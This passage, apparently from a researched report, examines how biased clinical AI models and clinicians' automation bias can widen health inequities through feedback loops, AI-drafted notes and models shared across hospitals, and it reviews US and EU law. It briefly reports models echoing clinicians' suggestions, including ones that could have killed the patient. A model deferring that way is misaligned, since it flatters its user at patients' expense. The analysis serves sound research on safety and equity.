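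Compared with working alone, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's list contained it and 5.4 points less often when the list omitted it. Omitting it caused a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning barely changed. The models also repeated an average of 32% of the clinician's suggestions that could have killed the patient. Running each case 20 times and keeping only suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5%. This filter removes errors a model makes occasionally, but it would keep a bias that appears in every run.

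Lopez and colleagues did not vary the patients' race or sex. But suppose a doctor suspects anxiety in a young woman with chest pain and mentions it in the prompt. If the model repeats the suggestion, the doctor's first impression will look like a second opinion. The doctor could avoid this by asking the model before stating a view, but might then rely too much on the model's answer.

The hotline experiment gives little sign that clinicians trusted advice more when it matched a stereotype, since they followed the biased and unbiased instructions about equally. Lay people followed the biased instructions somewhat more (odds multiplied by 3.82, compared with 2.87), but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

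### Is human review enough?

The EU's AI Act relies partly on human review. Vinas and colleagues describe it as requiring people to oversee AI in high-risk fields such as health care and to accept or reject its output. Such review is hard to defend as a sufficient safeguard, because clinicians in the experiments often accepted wrong advice even when they had the information to reject it.

The skin disease experiment offers some evidence in favour of review. When the model's suggestion was wrong, doctors replaced a correct first diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of cases. Committing to their own diagnosis before seeing the suggestion may have helped. But few of their first diagnoses were correct, so there were few correct ones to replace. Primary care doctors' accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points on these images, which could be due to chance. If 14% of their first diagnoses were right,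 as in the experiment overall, that drop would equal about one in 12 of their correct diagnoses.

Better design can make review more effective. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious errors. Some physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its accuracy for each case. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

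However, the ratings came from three other language models. Such ratings may work well for ordinary medical errors, but models can share a bias, as all five model families did in the emergency triage experiment with teams of models. A traffic light based on similar models could show green for a biased recommendation.

Reviewers can also share the model's bias. Nurses in California were already more likely to undertriage Black patients, so a model that does the same may look right to the person checking it. A hospital therefore needs to compare decisions and outcomes across many patients, as well as reviewing individual cases. People who ask a chatbot at home whether to see a doctor have no clinician to review the answer.

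### Simulated cases and real patients

All of these experiments used invented patients, written cases or stored images. In real care, clinicians might catch more bad recommendations because they can examine the patient and ask questions, but they might also miss more because they are busier and more often interrupted. The effect sizes in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many patients biased advice harms.

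Even the more realistic simulations leave this question open. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians interviewed a simulated patient by voice while an AI assisted them. The study measured their diagnoses and signs of overreliance, but not health outcomes.

Evidence from real care is scarce. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies that met its criteria. It rated all three that measured diagnostic accuracy as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of how they selected patients. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* also describes the real-world effects as inadequately characterised.

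None of the experiments on clinicians measured whether biased advice from a language model changed what happened to real patients, and none found that AI advice narrowed a gap between patient groups. The cost algorithm affected access to a real care programme, but patients with the highest scores qualified automatically, so their selection is little evidence of how clinicians respond to biased advice.

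## How biased models add to structural inequity in health care

Small differences that recur can produce structural inequity without anyone intending it. Suppose a patient has to get through five steps to reach a transplant waiting list, from a first blood test to a final evaluation. If 95% of group A and 90% of group B get through each step, 77% of group A and 59% of group B reach the list, so a gap of five percentage points at each step grows to 18 points by the end.

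A biased model can add to the gap at any of these steps. It can also change the records that later models learn from and repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it.

### When a prediction changes the next model's data

A model's advice affects which patients get care, and that care affects what goes into their records. If the label is a diagnosis, extra attention to a group can seem to confirm that the group is at higher risk.

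In this invented example, two groups of 1,000 patients have the same disease rate, 20%, and new patients arrive each year. Doctors find the disease only through check-ups, and the hospital can afford 1,000 of them a year. In the first year it checks 550 random patients from group A and 450 from group B. It then trains a model on the recorded diagnoses and divides the next year's check-ups in proportion to the square of each group's predicted risk. (The square represents a hospital that strongly favours high-risk patients.)

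| Year | Check-ups (A, B) | Recorded diagnoses (A, B) | Risk predicted from that record (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550, 450 | 110, 90 | 11.0%, 9.0% |
| 2 | 599, 401 | 120, 80 | 12.0%, 8.0% |
| 3 | 691, 309 | 138, 62 | 13.8%, 6.2% |
| 4 | 833, 167 | 167, 33 | 16.7%, 3.3% |

By the fourth year, group A seems to have five times the risk of group B, although the two groups are equally ill. If the hospital had divided the check-ups in proportion to predicted risk, the split would have stayed at 550 and 450, and the original inequality would have persisted without growing.

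The hospital could have noticed the error, because 20% of check-ups in each group found the disease every year. A model trained only on patients who had a check-up would have predicted equal risk for both groups. Real records are harder to correct this way, because doctors usually test people who already seem ill.

The opposite happens when the label is a harm that care can prevent. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) describe a score that predicts emergency admissions. Suppose a drug raises the risk of admission. Doctors who see a high score take the patient off the drug, and the patient stays out of hospital. If a developer then trains a new model on the original prescriptions and the later admissions, the model will underestimate the drug's danger. Liley and colleagues call this naive updating because the developer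 ignores the effect of the old score.

Let h(ρ) be a patient's actual risk after doctors have responded to a score of ρ. If each new model estimates risk perfectly, the scores follow the rule

next score = h(current score).

Suppose a patient has a 40% risk without help, and help lowers that risk by half the score ρ, so the risk with help is h(ρ) = 0.4 − 0.5ρ. Successive models give this kind of patient scores of 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and the scores settle at about 26.7%. This is the patient's risk with the help given at that score. A manager who ended the help because of the lower score would return the patient to a 40% risk.

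If doctors respond twice as strongly, h(ρ) = 0.4 − ρ and the scores alternate between 40% and 0%. Doctors would give the same kind of patient full attention under one version of the model and none under the next. Liley and colleagues prove that the scores end up alternating between two values whenever h has a slope of −1 or steeper at the point where h(ρ) = ρ, unless the scores start exactly at that point. Even when the scores settle, they generally don't lead to the best use of a limited budget.

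Recalibration can cause the same problem. If a model's warnings prevent admissions, its predictions will look too high compared with the new outcomes, and recalibration will lower them. Liley and colleagues also show that a more accurate model can appear to perform worse than its predecessor for this reason, so a hospital might reject an improvement.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't compare patient groups, but it suggests how a successful programme could end. If extra appointments keep uninsured patients out of hospital, the next model may score these patients as low-risk, and the hospital may then give the appointments to other patients.

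One remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score. Their outcomes show the risk without the model's influence, but these patients also lose any benefit from the model. Liley and colleagues say a hold-out set needs careful ethical consideration. Another remedy is to include doctors' responses in the model, which requires knowing what the doctors did and often measuring patients more than once.

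### Models that write the record

Most US hospitals use software that drafts notes from consultations, so models now also write some of the notes that later models will learn from. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared such drafts with the notes that clinicians signed. The study searched 66,297 pairs of note sections from outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine, for 251 terms that earlier research had linked to stigma.

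At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians removed a term from 3,307 sections but added one to 5,453, so by this measure their editing made the problem slightly worse overall.

The word list makes the totals hard to interpret. "Control" and "believes" account for just over half of all the matches in the drafts, and "blood pressure under control" stigmatizes nobody. The changes in particular words are more informative:

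| Term | Uses in AI drafts | Uses in final notes |
|---|---|---|
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| states | 360 | 1,674 |
| apparently | 38 or fewer | 1,148 |
| declined | 1,222 | 1,639 |
| refused | 38 or fewer | 167 |

Clinicians wrote almost all instances of "apparently" and "refused", which can suggest doubt or blame. They also added "poor historian", "unreliable" and "nonadherence". The drafting software seems to have used fewer of these words than the clinicians who corrected its drafts. But Zhou and colleagues had no notes written entirely without AI for comparison, and they didn't break the results down by race, sex or insurance, so we can't tell whether the software narrowed or widened the differences between groups that earlier studies found in clinicians' notes.

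A model can also produce stigmatizing language while it reasons about a case. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) summarises an August preprint by Yang, Gu and colleagues, who tested 107 models on 35 clinical tasks. They used a program validated by psychiatrists to search the models' reasoning for judgmental or stereotyping terms. The program found such terms in 84.06% of the 3,745 model-task combinations, and in 19.76% of combinations the model amplified stigma already present in the patients' notes.

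These percentages count combinations in which such language occurred at all. The rates were usually much lower, as these averages show, although the highest for any combination was 33.33%:

| Type of model | Stigma rate |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | 2.35% |
| Non-reasoning | 1.70% |
| Open-source | 1.97% |
| Proprietary | 1.60% |
| Medical | 1.80% |
| General-purpose | 2.00% |

The difference between medical and general-purpose models was not significant, so medical training offered no clear protection. Instructions in the prompt reduced the rate by up to 91.91% without making the models less accurate.

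Models with higher stigma rates tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.304). Yesil Science treats the stigmatizing language as a direct cause of the lower accuracy, but weaker models may do worse on both measures. Long reasoning could also raise stigma rates and lower accuracy. In related work by the same group, described in a talk announced by AMIA (the American Medical Informatics Association), asking models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy on clinical tasks.

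The study examined models' reasoning, which doesn't normally go into the patient's record. That reasoning could still reach a later model if a developer uses it as training data.

Other errors in AI-written notes may also affect some groups more. *AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors*, an article on Nurse.org, reports on a review by Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, which found that such tools can invent diagnoses and physical examinations and systematically perform worse for Black patients. Speech recognition is one possible source of errors. Zhou and colleagues cite a test with simulated consultations in which transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per note, and 19.5% of these, or nearly three per note, carried over into the note itself. If the software transcribes one group's speech less accurately, that group's records will contain more errors.

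### Learning from model-written notes

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies what happens when developers train new models on data labelled by older ones. In one example, a collection of photographs shows women who, from the pictures alone, could be either doctors or nurses, and two thirds are labelled "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". If the collection starts with 300 photographs and the model labels 300 more, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%.

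Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the resulting model's outputs are about as biased as its training data. This is different from the calibration of risk scores. Suppose training adds a bias of at most δ. In each round, people add m new examples and the model adds k. The bias can then never differ from that of the original human data by more than

(m + k) / m × δ.

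If δ is one percentage point, the limit is two points when people write half of the new notes and ten points when they write a tenth.

The researchers also tested feedback in three settings. In a small image collection, the results were stable, as the theory predicted. In a task of labelling what people in photographs were doing, gender bias grew considerably. Language models became more toxic and repetitive, more so when they searched for the most probable text than when they chose words partly at random.

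Suppose nurses gave triage level 3 to 60% of women with a certain kind of ambiguous chest pain and the more urgent level 2 to the rest. A model that always chooses the most probable level would give all of them level 3, and later models trained on its answers would no longer learn the more urgent decisions. Choosing levels at random in the same proportions would preserve the 60/40 split, but no hospital should decide a patient's priority at random. It would be better for hospitals to mark the model's decisions in the record and leave them out of future training data. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google similarly watermarked its translations so that it could recognise them later.

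The limit has two other weaknesses in medicine. It measures change from the original human data, so it doesn't account for bias already in those data. It also assumes that the human examples stay independent of the model, which they don't when clinicians edit a model's drafts. In the Irvine study, 83% of the draft sections that contained a listed term still had at least one after editing.

People may still draft most clinical notes. In a study reported by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital network, only 32% of the clinicians who used AI note-writing tools used them for more than half of their visits. As that share grows, hospitals will have fewer human-written notes to use in correcting a model.

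### One model in many hospitals

A model that underrates women's chest pain affects patients at every hospital that uses it, while a nurse with the same bias affects patients at only one. For example, many health systems used the kind of cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined.

Shared models can also make second opinions less useful. Suppose two hospitals each miss 10% of emergencies. If their errors are independent, a patient with an emergency who visits both has a 1% chance of being missed twice. If both hospitals use the same model and it fails on the same cases, that chance could be as high as 10%. The real difference is probably smaller, because many doctors learned from the same textbooks and their errors aren't independent either.

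Different models can share a bias too, as the emergency triage experiment with teams of models showed. But two hospitals with the same base model may get different answers, as happened with the two copies of Gemma 3 in the pain audit. The audits ran their cases outside hospitals, so they can't show how often a real patient would encounter the same error twice.

Bias can be easier to correct when many hospitals use the same product. If the company fixes the product, for instance by replacing a biased label, it can improve care at every hospital that installs the new version, without retraining thousands of clinicians.

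### Which hospitals test their models

A hospital can find a shared error only if someone tests the model on that hospital's patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from the supplier of their record system. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on local data, but only 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run local checks if they developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

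Testing seems to have become more common since. The federal data brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that about four fifths of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated it for accuracy and about three quarters for bias. Neither survey shows how thorough the checks were or what they found. Both cover predictive models, which are easier to check than a language model that writes notes or answers questions.

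Small hospitals also have too few patients for some tests. Telling a 10% miss rate from a 5% one takes about 430 emergencies from the smaller patient group. A hospital that sees 50 a year would need more than eight years to collect that many, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. Hospitals could pool their results, but only if they used the same version of the model in a similar way.

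A single test before purchase isn't enough. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulated a model running for 12 months while the outcome it predicted gradually changed in frequency. The model's ability to rank patients (an AUC of about 0.83) hardly changed, but its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12. Regular monitoring would have caught this by the sixth month. Chakraborty acknowledges that poorer hospitals may lack the data systems for such monitoring.

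If the hospitals that can't test their models also treat more poor or uninsured patients, undetected errors will be concentrated among people who already get less care. This can result from budgets and patient numbers alone, without anyone intending it.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. As DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, explains, this covers any provider that receives Medicare payments. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The text reproduced by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, first forbids providers to discriminate through such tools. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to:

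- identify tools whose inputs measure any of the protected characteristics
- reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the definition of these tools covers any technology that supports clinical decisions, but not software for scheduling, billing codes or staffing. A triage model clearly counts. It is less clear whether software that only drafts notes does, although its wording can affect later decisions.

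These duties are still in force. A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but only where they extended the ban to gender identity. The rest still applies, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), which does not list the section on decision support tools among the provisions struck down.

However, the duty to identify risky tools covers only those whose inputs measure race or another protected characteristic. The cost algorithm did not use race, so this duty would not have required a hospital to examine it for racial bias, although the general ban would still have applied. The duty may also not cover a language model that infers race from other details in a note. DLA Piper points out that the rule doesn't directly address implicit bias. The rule also doesn't specify which steps a provider must take to find the risk, according to a letter from the civil rights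 office of the US health department, HHS.

A second US rule requires developers of certified health record software to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they developed, trained and validated them. This information is often called a "model card". In December 2025, the federal office for health IT (ASTP/ONC) proposed abolishing the requirement, as its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes. Public comments closed on 27 February 2026, according to the office. The proposal does not change developers' duties, and Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advises them to keep their disclosures in place until a final rule removes the requirement.

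The office argues that model cards have no demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. That objection is reasonable if nobody reads the cards. But hospitals that can't run their own tests have little other information about a model, so abolishing the cards would probably affect those hospitals most. Section 1557 would still require them to look for discrimination, but they would have less information to do it with.

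The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. It also classes systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for medical use may fall outside both categories, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

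The duties on triage systems were originally set to start in August 2026 under the Act, and those on medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital therefore can't assume that a product on the market already meets these requirements.

### Harm shown so far

The best evidence of harm to real patients comes from tools simpler than language models. The cost algorithm limited Black patients' access to extra care, and the old kidney formula delayed their transplants. Both cases show that a biased calculation can become a structural problem when many institutions adopt it, and that its users may not notice for years.

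Researchers have separately studied language models' biased recommendations, clinicians' responses and AI-written notes, but they have not yet connected these to show that a language model's bias worsened a group's health. The feedback loops are also still projections for clinical language models, because Liley and colleagues used mathematics and simulated examples, and Taori and Hashimoto tested images and general text.

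The harm may still exist. A hospital that doesn't compare outcomes between groups would not detect it, and a gap that grows over several rounds of retraining would take years to appear.

### Compared with the care patients get now

A biased model could still improve on current care, which is also biased. Emergency staff in Atlanta gave painkillers to Black patients with broken limbs less often than to white ones, while current models showed almost no racial difference in the pain audit by Young and Matthews. The audit used written cases, which are much simpler than real emergency care, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they make it plausible that a good model would treat some patients more equally than clinicians do.

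Models are also easier to audit than people. A researcher can run a counterfactual test on a model a thousand times and repeat it after a repair, but can't do this with a nurse, who would remember the case. Such audits still require access to the model and money for testing. A model's consistency is also a disadvantage when it is wrong, because the patient can't get a better answer on the next shift, as they might from a different nurse.

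The argument that chatbots improve access to health advice is harder to dismiss. Some people ask chatbots about their health largely because of the cost of seeing a provider. For someone who would otherwise get no advice, a chatbot that is somewhat less accurate for their group may still be better than nothing. But it could do harm if it wrongly told them to stay at home, or if a health system used it as a reason not to provide a doctor. Poorer patients might then get only AI, while wealthier patients see a doctor who also uses it.

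To find out whether a model reduces inequity, researchers would need to compare care with and without it, preferably by randomly assigning clinics or shifts. They would have to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on the model or on clinicians' labels, such as whether patients later deteriorated. They would also need to report results separately for each patient group, because a model can improve care for everyone and leave the gap unchanged, as GPT-4's advice did in the trial with 50 physicians. To measure the effects of feedback, they would have to continue the comparison through several model updates.

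Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose clinicians miss 10% of emergencies in women and 5% in men, and a model cuts the rate for women to 7.5% without changing the rate for men. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap had halved, researchers would need about 3,200 emergencies in each of four groups (women and men, with and without the model), or nearly 13,000 in total. Few hospitals could run this trial alone. A comparison for people who use chatbots at home would be even harder, because many never see a doctor and so leave no medical record of what happened next.
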